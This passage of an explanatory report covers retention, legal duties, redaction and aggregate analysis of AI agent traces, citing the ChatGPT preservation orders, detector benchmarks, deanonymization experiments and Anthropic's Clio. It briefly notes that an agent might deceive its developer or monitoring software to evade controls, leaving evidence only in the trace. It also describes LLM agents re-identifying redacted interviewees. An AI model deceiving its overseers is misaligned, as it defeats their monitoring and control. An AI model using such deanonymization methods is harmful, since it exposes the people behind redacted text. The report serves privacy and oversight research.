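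The postponement covers the part of the Act containing Articles 12, 19 and 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different part, but they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems are also postponed. These two articles will therefore probably have little effect before the same dates.

### Reporting incidents without the trace

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate reporting duty under the AI Act. They can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply. Under the code, they have two days to file a first report on serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's parameters, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must also explain the chain of events and describe the model outputs that contributed.

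California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers a narrower set of incidents. They include harm from a catastrophic risk and deaths or injuries that result from losing control of a model. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report can be short, with the date, a plain description and the reason the incident qualifies.

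Neither regime requires a developer to store every trace in case something goes wrong. A developer with a ZDR customer might learn of an incident from the customer, a news report or its own classifiers. It could then report the model version, the account, the time and the classifier's result, but it would need the customer's copy of the trace to describe what the model wrote. The code calls for developers to provide information to the best of their knowledge, so a gap in the report is not necessarily a violation. It also calls for them to look for incidents in outside sources, such as press reports and research papers.

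Outside sources are most useful for detecting incidents with visible victims. If an agent deceives the software that monitors it, the only evidence may be in the trace. A developer that never stored the trace may not discover the deception, and SB 53's reporting deadline starts only on discovery. Customer-held monitoring would help only if its software recognized the deception.

### Compulsory records at US brokerages

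US broker-dealers, which trade securities for clients or themselves, have much older record-keeping duties. Under Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), they must keep the business communications they send and receive, including internal ones, for three years. They must store electronic records so that nobody can overwrite them, or keep an audit trail from which they can re-create the original. Since 2021 the SEC has imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on firms that failed to keep business messages, many of them sent from employees' personal phones.

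If Pell worked at a brokerage and her agent emailed an offer to a client, the firm would have to keep the email. The rule does not clearly cover the agent's search results or the model's reasoning. It is also unclear whether her instruction to the agent counts as an internal communication, although a cautious firm would keep it. The firm could still use ZDR if its own system archived the messages. However, the records it must keep might not show why an email went to the wrong person.

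### Litigation holds

A litigation hold suspends an organization's normal deletion of records that may be evidence. In the United States, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party reasonably expects a lawsuit, and covers relevant information the party controls. If the party loses electronic evidence because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the evidence can't be replaced, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the party destroyed the evidence to keep it from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavorable to the party that destroyed it.

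The duty does not normally require a company to create records it would never have kept. A company that has always used ZDR is therefore in a better position than one that turns it on after receiving a legal complaint.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

The best-known dispute over AI logs began in December 2023, when The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and other publishers later brought similar suits. The publishers allege that OpenAI trained its models on their articles without permission and that ChatGPT reproduces those articles for users. They wanted users' conversations to measure how often this happens, but OpenAI was removing deleted chats from its systems within 30 days.

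In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything and asked instead whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. By May 13, OpenAI still had not said whether it would do so, and Wang's *Order* (2025) directed it to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

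Wang explained her concern in a second *Order* (2025) three days later. Someone who had used ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and delete the evidence, so the remaining chats might not be representative. Suppose, for example, that users delete 10% of their chats, and that ChatGPT copies an article in 1 of every 10,000 chats they keep but 1 of every 1,000 they delete. The true rate would be 1.9 per 10,000, but a sample of the remaining chats would show about half that.

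In its June objection, OpenAI (2025) called this theory speculation, saying nobody had produced evidence that users were deleting chats to hide what they had done. OpenAI already had tens of billions of conversations to sample. It said the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the data was irrelevant to their claims, and that full compliance would take months of engineering and break its promises to users.

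OpenAI's strongest argument was that business customers could not select individual API logs for deletion, so the fear of selective deletion did not apply to them. Wang still kept API traffic under the order, and District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's challenge on June 26. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

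The order exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers and API customers with zero data retention, according to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025). The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and all other API traffic. If an agent processed other people's emails through OpenAI's standard API, the order could therefore have required OpenAI to keep them.

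The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended the duty to preserve new data as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of listed web domains, mostly news sites, wherever the users were. Lightcap wrote that, as of October 2025, the stored data came from April to September of that year and only a small legal and security team could access it.

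### The order to hand over 20 million conversations

The publishers also wanted to examine chats that OpenAI had kept in the normal way. They first asked for 120 million conversations, then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million. OpenAI drew these at random from conversations dated December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded those of business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

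In October 2025, OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works. On November 7, Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. She concluded that a complete analysis also required the seemingly irrelevant logs, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Calculating how often ChatGPT copies articles requires including the chats in which it doesn't. Those chats also bear on OpenAI's defense of fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without a license.

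OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of the chats were irrelevant, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. Stein upheld Wang's order on January 5, 2026. He accepted that users had a privacy interest, but found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the court's confidentiality rules protected it well enough. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Isn't Privileged Confirmed* (2026), a later opinion cited his ruling to support the view that users lack substantial privacy interests in conversations they voluntarily disclosed to a platform that normally keeps them.

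That reasoning fits agent traces poorly, because many of the people whose information is in them never used the agent. A judge deciding whether to order disclosure of the traces has good reason to weigh those people's interests separately.

OpenAI produced the sample in December 2025, after software had made more than 19 billion redactions. Wang said this was over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable." OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on January 22. In March, Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million logs, also without identifying details. These logs predate OpenAI's filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

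OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* states that the company complied with the order for 20 million chats and that its access controls are designed to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant material. OpenAI notes that Anthropic was willing to produce five million user conversations in another case, but argues that this sets no precedent.

### The dispute over sanctions

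In July 2026, the publishers jointly asked the court to punish OpenAI for how it handled the evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued and kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order. OpenAI had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample because the originals were gone, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error.

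The publishers also allege that OpenAI misled the court about what it could do with its logs. An OpenAI employee testified that 20 million records were far more than he had ever de-identified with the company's tool, but according to the motion, OpenAI already had a de-identified collection of 78 million. The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats and to find that ChatGPT's logs contain substantial copying of their work.

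OpenAI denied in 2025 that it had destroyed data in response to the lawsuit. On August 14, 2026, it told the court that the publishers had mischaracterized events and based their motion on routine practices, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). As of November 2, both sides were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, in which a judge decides claims without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

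### When a customer demands erasure

Suppose it is January 2028 and Aldgate also uses its agent to assess whether Irish customers can pay in installments. This is a credit assessment, so the AI Act's duty to keep logs applies. The customer who had a stroke lives in Dublin. She learns that the agent sent her details to Paula Marsh and asks Aldgate to erase everything it has about her. Other customers have already threatened to sue over the leak, so Aldgate has placed Pell's trace under a litigation hold.

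Under the GDPR, Aldgate can refuse to erase data that it needs for legal claims or to comply with an obligation under EU or national law. It has to apply these exceptions to each record separately.

| Record | Which rule prevails | What Aldgate does |
|---|---|---|
| The customer list attached to the email | The litigation hold | Keeps a locked copy until the claims end |
| The log of her credit assessment | The AI Act's log duty | Keeps the required events for at least six months |
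| Traces of routine jobs that mention her | Her right to erasure, if Aldgate no longer needs them | Deletes her data |
| Spare copies on laptops or with the model provider | Her right to erasure, if the locked copy is complete | Deletes them or tells the provider to do so |

The hold takes priority for the customer list because Aldgate needs the list to establish whose data leaked. Her row in the list could also help her if she decided to sue. Aldgate should use the locked copy only for the dispute, which means its engineers could not keep studying it to improve the agent.

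The credit log is harder because the two laws refer to each other. The AI Act requires the log to be kept for six months unless data protection law provides otherwise, while the GDPR's right to erasure does not apply where a legal obligation requires the data to be kept. A sensible way to satisfy both is to keep the events and erase any content the log does not need, so Aldgate could replace her name with a code and remove the service note. But if the agent had refused her credit because of the stroke, the note would be evidence of the kind of risk the log is meant to reveal, and Aldgate would have reason to keep it.

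Aldgate must normally answer her within a month. It has to explain what it is keeping and why, and tell her that she can complain to the regulator. Once the claims are over and no other duty applies, it must delete the rest.

Aldgate's position would be less clear if the lawsuit were in the United States. A US preservation order is not a legal obligation under EU law, so Aldgate would have to rely on the exception for legal claims and show that it needed her data for that case. The US court might order Aldgate to keep the data anyway. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a foreign law against disclosing evidence does not prevent a US court from ordering a party to produce it. OpenAI faced a similar conflict in 2025 and preserved Europeans' chats for more than four months. The stipulation released that data from preservation but left open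 whether the GDPR had allowed OpenAI to keep it.

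## Removing personal data and secrets from traces

An outside lab investigating why Aldgate's agent confused the two Marshes would not need the customers' addresses or the mail password. Redaction removes or replaces such items before anyone reads the trace. Current software does this well for items with a fixed form, such as email addresses, but regularly misses others. The remaining text can still identify people. Redaction can also remove the evidence the lab needs.

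### How a redaction pipeline works

Agents usually save a trace as nested records, so the pipeline first splits it into typed fields: messages, tool names, tool arguments and tool outputs. The field names later help identify secrets, since a value stored under "mail_password" is probably a password even if it doesn't look like one.

To find secrets, the software matches the text against patterns, because many services issue keys with a fixed prefix and length. It also measures how random a string looks, usually with Shannon entropy:

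H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string's characters that are character i. "passwordpassword" scores 2.75 bits per character, while a string of 20 different characters scores 4.3. Some scanners also try a suspected key on the service that issued it, which confirms that the key is a secret if it works. A key that fails may still be a secret, because the service may be unreachable from outside the company.

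Suppose Aldgate's mail password is "stairlift2024." Only the field name shows that this string is a password, because it fits no known key format and is too short for some randomness checks. One of the scanners examined in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) checks randomness only in quoted strings of at least 20 characters.

Names and addresses have no fixed form, so the pipeline looks for them with a trained recognizer, a model that labels each word as part of a name, an address or neither. Microsoft's Presidio, an open-source tool, combines a recognizer with patterns. Large language models can also find sensitive statements that contain no name or number, such as the mention of surgery in the handover note. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) reports that patterns and recognizers caught only 36% of such context-dependent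 items in simulated agent traces. In a small test, a language model caught 39 of 40.

The pipeline then replaces each item with a placeholder, ideally the same one every time the item appears. It can compute the placeholder from the item and a secret key. *CIDR* (2026), a collection of industrial source code, gives each programmer a single pseudonym across hundreds of saved changes, and its curators keep the key secret. Anyone with the key and a staff list could compute every employee's pseudonym and identify the programmers in the collection.

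An ordinary text scan can miss personal data in less obvious places:

- A file path such as /Users/joan.pell/rennick/ contains the user's name. opentraces, a tool for publishing coding-agent sessions, replaces parts of file paths with hashes.
- Comments in code can name colleagues, and old versions of a file can contain a password that someone later deleted. *CIDR*'s pipeline therefore rewrites each project's history as well as its current files.
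- Base64, a common way of writing files as text, turns "Paul Marsh" into UGF1bCBNYXJzaA==, so the software has to decode such text before scanning it.
- Screenshots require software that reads text in images, and a face could still identify someone. Baumann and colleagues did not collect the images that developers attached to their prompts.

The last step is to audit the result. *CIDR*'s pipeline scans its own output and withholds any project that still contains a secret or serious personal data. A second scan may repeat the first one's mistakes, so people should also read a random sample. Even a clean sample doesn't prove that the detector catches everything. A detector that misses 1% of sensitive items has about a 5% chance of catching all 300 sensitive items in a sample, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

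Parts of Pell's trace might look like this before and after redaction:

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | From Paul Marsh, Rennick: "The motors were fine when they left us." | From PERSON-1, COMPANY-1: "The motors were fine when they left us." |
| 4 | A customer's name and address; "lives alone, stroke in 2024" | PERSON-3, ADDRESS-1; note removed |
| 5 | mail_password = stairlift2024 | mail_password = SECRET-1 |
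| 6 | "Marsh" matches Paul Marsh and Paula Marsh | "NAME-1" matches PERSON-1 and PERSON-2 |
| 7 | Email to Paula Marsh, customer list attached | Email to PERSON-2, customer list attached |

The lab can still see that Aldgate's dispute was with PERSON-1 and that the agent wrote to PERSON-2.

### How accurate the detectors are

Two measures describe a detector's accuracy. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are sensitive, and recall is the share of sensitive items that the detector flags:

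precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

If a trace contains 100 sensitive items and the software flags 120 items, 90 of them correctly, its precision is 75% and its recall is 90%. Ten sensitive items stay exposed, and the analyst loses 30 harmless ones.

Recent measurements vary widely. The *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi et al., 2026) tested a small open-weight model that OpenAI released for redaction. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal et al., 2026) compared five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested nine secret scanners on web applications. Ogundoyin and Ikram measured their agent figures on values with a set format, such as account numbers, before tuning their detector.

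| Detector | Tested on | Precision | Recall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Filter | Synthetic personal data in six languages | 94% | 98% | de Bourcy and colleagues |
| Privacy Filter | Secrets in source code | 75% | 96.5% | de Bourcy and colleagues |
| SecretSifter, the best of nine scanners | Secrets in web applications | 86% | 78% | *Secrets That Survive Everything* |
| Presidio | Highly sensitive personal data | Not reported | 7% | Vats and colleagues |
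| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Highly sensitive personal data | Not reported | 77% | Vats and colleagues |
| Patterns and recognizers | Agents' logs | Not reported | 84% | Ogundoyin and Ikram |
| Patterns and recognizers | Agents' tool outputs | Not reported | 72% | Ogundoyin and Ikram |
| Patterns and recognizers | Agents' tool arguments | Not reported | 39% | Ogundoyin and Ikram |

Tool arguments are probably hard because they contain bare values without a sentence around them. Privacy Filter also does worse on bare values. It found 92% of phone numbers when a phrase such as "this is my home landline number" came first, but only 32% when the number stood alone. Its recall for addresses fell from 41% to 21%. A pipeline that scans Aldgate's customer table should therefore give the detector the column headings along with the cells.

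Detectors also miss types of information their designers didn't include. Privacy Filter has eight categories, including names, addresses and secrets, but none for health or confidential business terms. It would probably leave "lives alone, stroke in 2024" and Pell's 30% limit in place. *RedAct* (2026) addresses a related problem by rewriting traces to hide a company's reusable know-how, such as formulas and thresholds, while keeping evidence for auditors.

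Secret scanners can miss a key because of a single character. Mishra found that Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, missed several kinds of key when a comma or closing parenthesis came right after them, as often happens in code. Another scanner missed keys for the email service SendGrid that ended in a hyphen, which is one in 64. TruffleHog didn't have these problems, but it covered only six of the ten key types tested when each key appeared alone. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports that agents also expose passwords through printed output and plain-language instructions, which existing detectors don't cover.

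False alarms are common too. On ten popular code repositories, *Argus* (2025) counted 370 from TruffleHog and 635 from Gitleaks.

A good score on one benchmark is weak evidence of performance elsewhere, partly because benchmarks define personal data differently. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) relabeled one well-known dataset under stricter definitions. In five categories, 59% to 86% of the positive examples were positive only under the original labels. One of these labels marked "YV9022888" as a passport number although the sentence didn't mention a passport. *PIIBench* (2026) merged ten datasets, and no system it tested scored above 0.14 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

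Aldgate would learn more by labeling some of its own traces and testing the software on them. Ogundoyin and Ikram did this with their simulated traces and raised recall on local phone numbers from 20% to 99% by adding one pattern. Recall on names may be harder to improve. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) tested Privacy Filter on 32 datasets and found that it detected email addresses most easily and people's names least easily.

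### Why long traces defeat accurate detectors

Even very high recall leaves something behind in a long trace. If a detector catches each sensitive item with probability r, and its misses are independent, the chance that it catches all n items is rⁿ. At 99% recall and 200 items:

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

The software therefore cleans the trace completely only about 13% of the time, and misses two items on average. It would need a recall of 99.97% to have a 95% chance of catching all 200 items. The names and addresses in Aldgate's customer table alone come to 424 items, and at 99% recall the chance of catching all of them would be about 1.4%.

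In practice, misses are correlated. A detector that fails to recognize one address in Aldgate's table will probably miss many others in the same format. This makes a fully clean trace more likely than the formula suggests, but when the detector does fail, it may expose hundreds of people at once.

The pipeline can improve these odds by replacing a name everywhere in a trace once it detects a single mention. Suppose Paula Marsh's name appears five times and the detector catches each mention with 90% probability. If the pipeline treats the mentions separately, there is a 41% chance that at least one remains. If it replaces them all after one detection, the name remains only when the detector misses all five, which happens once in 100,000 such traces. For tables, removing a whole column is safer still. The lab does not need the service notes, so the software can delete that column without deciding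 which of the 212 notes are sensitive.

### Identifying people from what remains

A text can identify someone even after software has removed every name. Several recent experiments used interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025 after redacting some details. In the interviews, 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, described how they use AI.

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) had an AI agent search the web for the published work mentioned in the 24 interviews with scientists that referred to any. The agent found the right publication in six cases. Some were theses with a single author, which identified the interviewee. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called its redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard."

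Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify the people in 33 of the scientists' interviews. Their agent named 11 people. The researchers judged nine of these correct but had no answer key, so they also tested 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn. They summarized each person's posts, removed names and links, and gave the summary to an agent with web search. The agent identified 226 of the users (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. People who link their profiles to LinkedIn are probably easier to identify than most.

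In a larger test, Lermen and colleagues matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Language models found 45% of the matches at 99% precision, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched all 1,250 Anthropic interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. This is far below Li's 25%, mainly because most participants had not described a published project. To measure success against known answers, Wen and Li then generated 822 synthetic interviews based on public facts about real people. The five most accurate of 15 model setups each identified 47% to 48% of these people. Three open-weight models identified 15% to 28% without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training.

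Wen and Li also tested ordinary redaction on 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved. Masking names and similar items with Presidio reduced the average success rate from 75% to 62%, but the strongest model still identified 85%. The remaining clues were mostly ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a time period.

Pell's trace contains clues of this kind. A stairlift company's dispute with a supplier over failed motors is rare, and a trade magazine or court filing might mention it. Writing style can also help an attacker, and Lermen and colleagues list it among the features a model can extract from a person's posts. More text can make a person easier to identify. When Lermen and colleagues linked Reddit users' film comments across different forums, they matched 3% of users with one film in common and 48% of users with at least ten, at 90%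 precision.

None of these experiments used agent traces. Most of a trace is tool outputs, which may reveal less about the user's habits than an interview does. But they can describe many other people, and they often contain exact dates, project names and amounts that people rarely mention in an interview.

### What redaction costs the analyst

If the software replaced every name in Pell's trace with PERSON, the trace would show the agent looking up PERSON, finding PERSON and PERSON, and emailing PERSON, and nothing would look wrong. Numbered placeholders could be worse if the software restarted its numbering in each field. Paul would then be PERSON-1 in the dispute emails and Paula would be PERSON-1 in the header of the offer, so the agent would appear to have written to the right person.

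*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) measured whether programs could still repair agents' failures from exported traces. One program lost three repairs when the export supplied facts about how values compared, but kept them when the export gave each value a pseudonym that stayed the same throughout a run. An export could lose the evidence needed for a repair and still reveal the customer's identity, so removing more information does not always protect people better.

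Consistent placeholders let the lab see that the agent chose the wrong recipient, but not why, because they hide the fact that PERSON-1 and PERSON-2 have almost the same name. Aldgate could add a note saying that the surnames are identical and the first names differ by one letter, but only if it already suspected that the resemblance mattered.

Redaction affects some analyses less. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) found that masking names, emails and phone numbers barely affected its method for identifying which agent in a team wrote each text. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) tried to link separate attacks to the same campaign. Removing tool arguments and responses made almost no difference on its main dataset, because the method relied mostly on the order of the tool calls. Removing the prompts did more damage on traces from existing agent frameworks. The paper recommends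 keeping the order of the calls and at least a short summary of the session.

A filter with low precision can also remove harmless text that analysts may need. At 75% precision on source code, a quarter of the text that Privacy Filter marks as secret is harmless. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that it can mistake hashes and sample credentials for real secrets, and an engineer might need one of those hashes to tell which version of a program the agent ran. In an extreme case, a judge called the ChatGPT logs "unusable" after 19 billion redactions.

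### Deletion, placeholders, substitutes and rewrites

| Method | What it preserves | What it loses | Effect on Pell's trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The order of the steps | The content and the links between steps | The lab sees an email but not who received it |
| Consistent placeholders | Who did what to whom | Spelling and meaning | The wrong recipient is visible, but the similar names are not |
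| Realistic substitutes | Readable text and formats | The true facts | "Karl Webb" and "Karla Webb" preserve the resemblance |
| Synthetic rewrite | The general course of events | Exact wording, and perhaps the mistake | The rewritten agent might email the right person |

If the software replaces names with realistic substitutes, a real name it missed does not stand out. Substitutes can also keep a value's format. Ogundoyin and Ikram used format-preserving encryption, which turns an account number into another number of the same form that someone with the key can convert back. But the software must choose names carefully. If it gave the Marshes different surnames, such as "Karl Webb" and "Susan Bell," the agent's mistake would make no sense.

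Language models can replace sensitive facts in a trace without breaking it. *Indistinguishable Agents* (2026), which trains agents to protect private information, used a model to change such facts in records of tool calls, for example by replacing one diagnosis with another. The model left names, dates and the structure of the records alone. Of 493 records, 428 passed automatic checks that the number of steps had not changed and that the text had changed neither too much nor too little.

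False details do not reliably prevent identification. When Wen and Li replaced identifying facts with plausible false ones, the average success rate of identification fell from 75% to 34%, but several models attributed the contradictions to transcription errors and kept the right candidate. They also warn that a defense can do harm by leading an attacker to an uninvolved person. As an alternative, they trained a small model on attackers' searches to recognize phrases that identify people. Deleting those phrases reduced the success rate to 35% and changed only 2.6% of the text.

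In a synthetic rewrite, a language model writes a new version of the whole text. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) describes systems in which one model rewrites a text, another tries to infer private facts from the rewrite, and the two repeat this until the second model fails. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) found that rewriting offered a fairly balanced compromise between privacy and usefulness. For clinical records, summarizing each record and then expanding the summary generally produced data that was no more useful than rewriting alone, and sometimes less useful.

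Rewriting can also fail to hide the sensitive fact. Ogundoyin and Ikram's software turned "pending harassment lawsuit" into "pending legal matter," which their detector still flagged as a disclosure. In a test of 35 rewrites, eight failed three times in a row, and the software redacted those passages instead.

Rewrites suit training data better than failure analysis, because an analyst who finds something odd in a rewritten trace cannot tell whether the agent or the rewriting model caused it. For the misdirected email, Aldgate would do better to use consistent placeholders for most people, give the Marshes two similar invented names, and delete the service notes and the password.

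### Redacting before the trace leaves the user's machine

Whoever redacts a trace needs access to the original. If the provider or the lab did it, Aldgate would have to send them the customers' details first, so several tools redact traces on the user's computer instead. Privacy Filter is small enough to run on a laptop. The agent software fast-agent can run it locally before saving or uploading a trace, according to fast-agent's *OpenAI Privacy Filter Session Export*. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a tool that removes known secrets from a session, checks it with TruffleHog and a language model, and uploads it only if it passes. But if that language model runs in the cloud, the session leaves the user's computer before the check is complete.

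Researchers can also collect less data. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) used recorded coding sessions to simulate how developers direct their agents. It replaced passwords and identifying details in the recordings while they were still on participants' computers, uploaded only the parts it needed, and deleted the uploads after the experiment.

Local redaction does not change the copy that the model provider received during the run. To protect that copy, Aldgate would have to redact tool outputs before the agent read them. But an agent that sees only PERSON-2 cannot look up that person's address unless other software converts the placeholder back.

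opentraces lets users review a session before uploading it. Pell would notice Rennick's name, but she might not recognize an encoded file or read all 212 rows. fast-agent calls its own filter "best-effort" and advises users to review the result.

If Aldgate does the redaction, it can keep the list that links placeholders to people, although its own copy of the trace then remains personal data under the GDPR. The lab could ask whether PERSON-1 and PERSON-2 have similar names, and Aldgate could answer without revealing either name.

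## Finding patterns across traces without reading them

In aggregate analysis, software reads many traces and people see only statistics and short descriptions of groups, whereas redaction prepares a trace for a person to read. Aggregate analysis works well for common behavior, such as how often users let an agent act without approval, but badly for rare failures, because the steps that hide individuals also hide anything that happens only a few times.

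### How Clio works

The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe these steps:

1. **Extract facets.** A facet is one attribute of a conversation. Ordinary code computes simple facets, such as the number of turns. For others, a small language model answers a question such as "What is the user's overall request?" in a sentence or two, with instructions to leave out private information.
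2. **Embed.** Another model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. **Cluster.** An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k groups. It assigns each embedding to the nearest of k center points, moves each center to the average of its group, and repeats.
4. **Drop small groups.** The software discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
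5. **Describe.** A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster, along with some from other clusters for contrast. It writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
6. **Audit.** A model reads the summaries and removes clusters that still contain private information.
7. **Build a hierarchy.** The software arranges thousands of clusters under broader headings for analysts to browse.

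In 2024, a run on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $49, assuming 1,000 tokens per conversation. Nearly all of that was for extracting facets. At the same prices, a run on the same number of agent traces, at 100,000 tokens each, would cost about $2,500.

If Clio processed Pell's errand, the extracted request might be "settle a dispute with a supplier over faulty parts." That request would leave out the names, the stroke and the password, but it would also leave out the mistake of emailing the wrong Marsh. To find such mistakes, an analyst would need to add a facet such as "Did the agent contact anyone the user did not intend?"

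### How Anthropic tested Clio

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, on topics they had chosen. Clio sorted 94% of them correctly into 20 broad categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, it sorted 84% correctly.

The researchers also read 200 real conversations and found that 96% of the extracted summaries were accurate. Most errors involved long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests. This could be a bigger problem for agents, whose traces are usually longer than chats. In a separate check of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of the conversations in a typical cluster did not clearly belong there.

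The Clio paper scored the output of each stage for privacy on a five-point scale, using 5,000 real conversations. Information counted as private if it could identify a person or a small group, such as a business with 15 employees. None of the final clusters contained private information. That is encouraging, but it does not establish how often leaks would occur in a run on a million conversations, or how Clio would perform against someone trying to cause one.

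Anthropic also uses Clio to look for abuse, with much weaker privacy protection. These runs skip the minimum group sizes and the final audit, and a small number of authorized staff can link the results to accounts. One run revealed many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them.

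Clio also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers, which had flagged résumé advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, and staff then used Clio to look for problems they had not anticipated. Anthropic's safety runs of Clio covered some API traffic but excluded certain accounts, including those of trusted organizations with zero data retention.

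### From Clio to Anthropic Insights

Anthropic has since renamed Clio to "Anthropic Insights" and opened it to a few outside research groups. In a pilot that Anthropic described in August 2026, groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR designed their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations from April and May. METR studied Claude Code sessions to estimate how much time coding agents save. The researchers received cluster descriptions and counts, but never the conversations.

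Errors in the questions were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The outside groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare the answers with the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on the Claude data. Anthropic withheld one facet from the Oxford group because it suspected a badly worded prompt had distorted the results.

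Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that if a question asks Claude to identify a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even where nothing went wrong. The cluster descriptions can then exaggerate the problem, for example by describing agreement with the user as "uncritical sycophancy." Anthropic recommends letting Claude answer that nothing was notable. It also warns that the published accuracy figures apply only to conversation topics, since the 2024 tests did not cover judgments about a model's behavior or a user's feelings.

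Cluster sizes are also an unreliable measure of how common something is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and each conversation goes into only one cluster, even though about 10% of conversations cover several topics. Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories to measure frequency, and using the open-ended clusters to explore what each category contains.

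In OpenAI's published research on ChatGPT, software removed identifying details, five classifiers assigned preset labels, and OpenAI published only results that combined data from at least 100 users. Preset labels reduce the chance that a private detail will slip into a description, but they also make it harder to discover something unexpected.

### Measuring how much autonomy agents have

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) applied the same kind of analysis to agents. It used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the public API, which covers thousands of customers, and data from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions. Some of the Claude Code analyses used samples of 500,000 sessions, turns or interruptions.

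For each API call, Claude rated the risk of the action and the agent's autonomy from 1 to 10, and judged whether a person was involved. Software then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores.

| Source | Finding |
|---|---|
| API | Software engineering accounted for nearly half of tool calls |
| API | 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard |
| API | 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way |
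| API | 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible |
| Claude Code | A typical turn lasted about 45 seconds |
| Claude Code | The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier |
| Claude Code | New users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40% |
| Claude Code | New users interrupted 5% of turns, and experienced users about 9% |

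The last two rows suggest that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often while it is working. This result is fairly solid because Claude Code records approvals and interruptions directly, so it does not depend on a model's interpretation of the trace. Claude Code also stopped to ask questions more often on more complex tasks, and on the most complex ones it did so more often than users interrupted it.

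### Why API calls could not be joined into sessions

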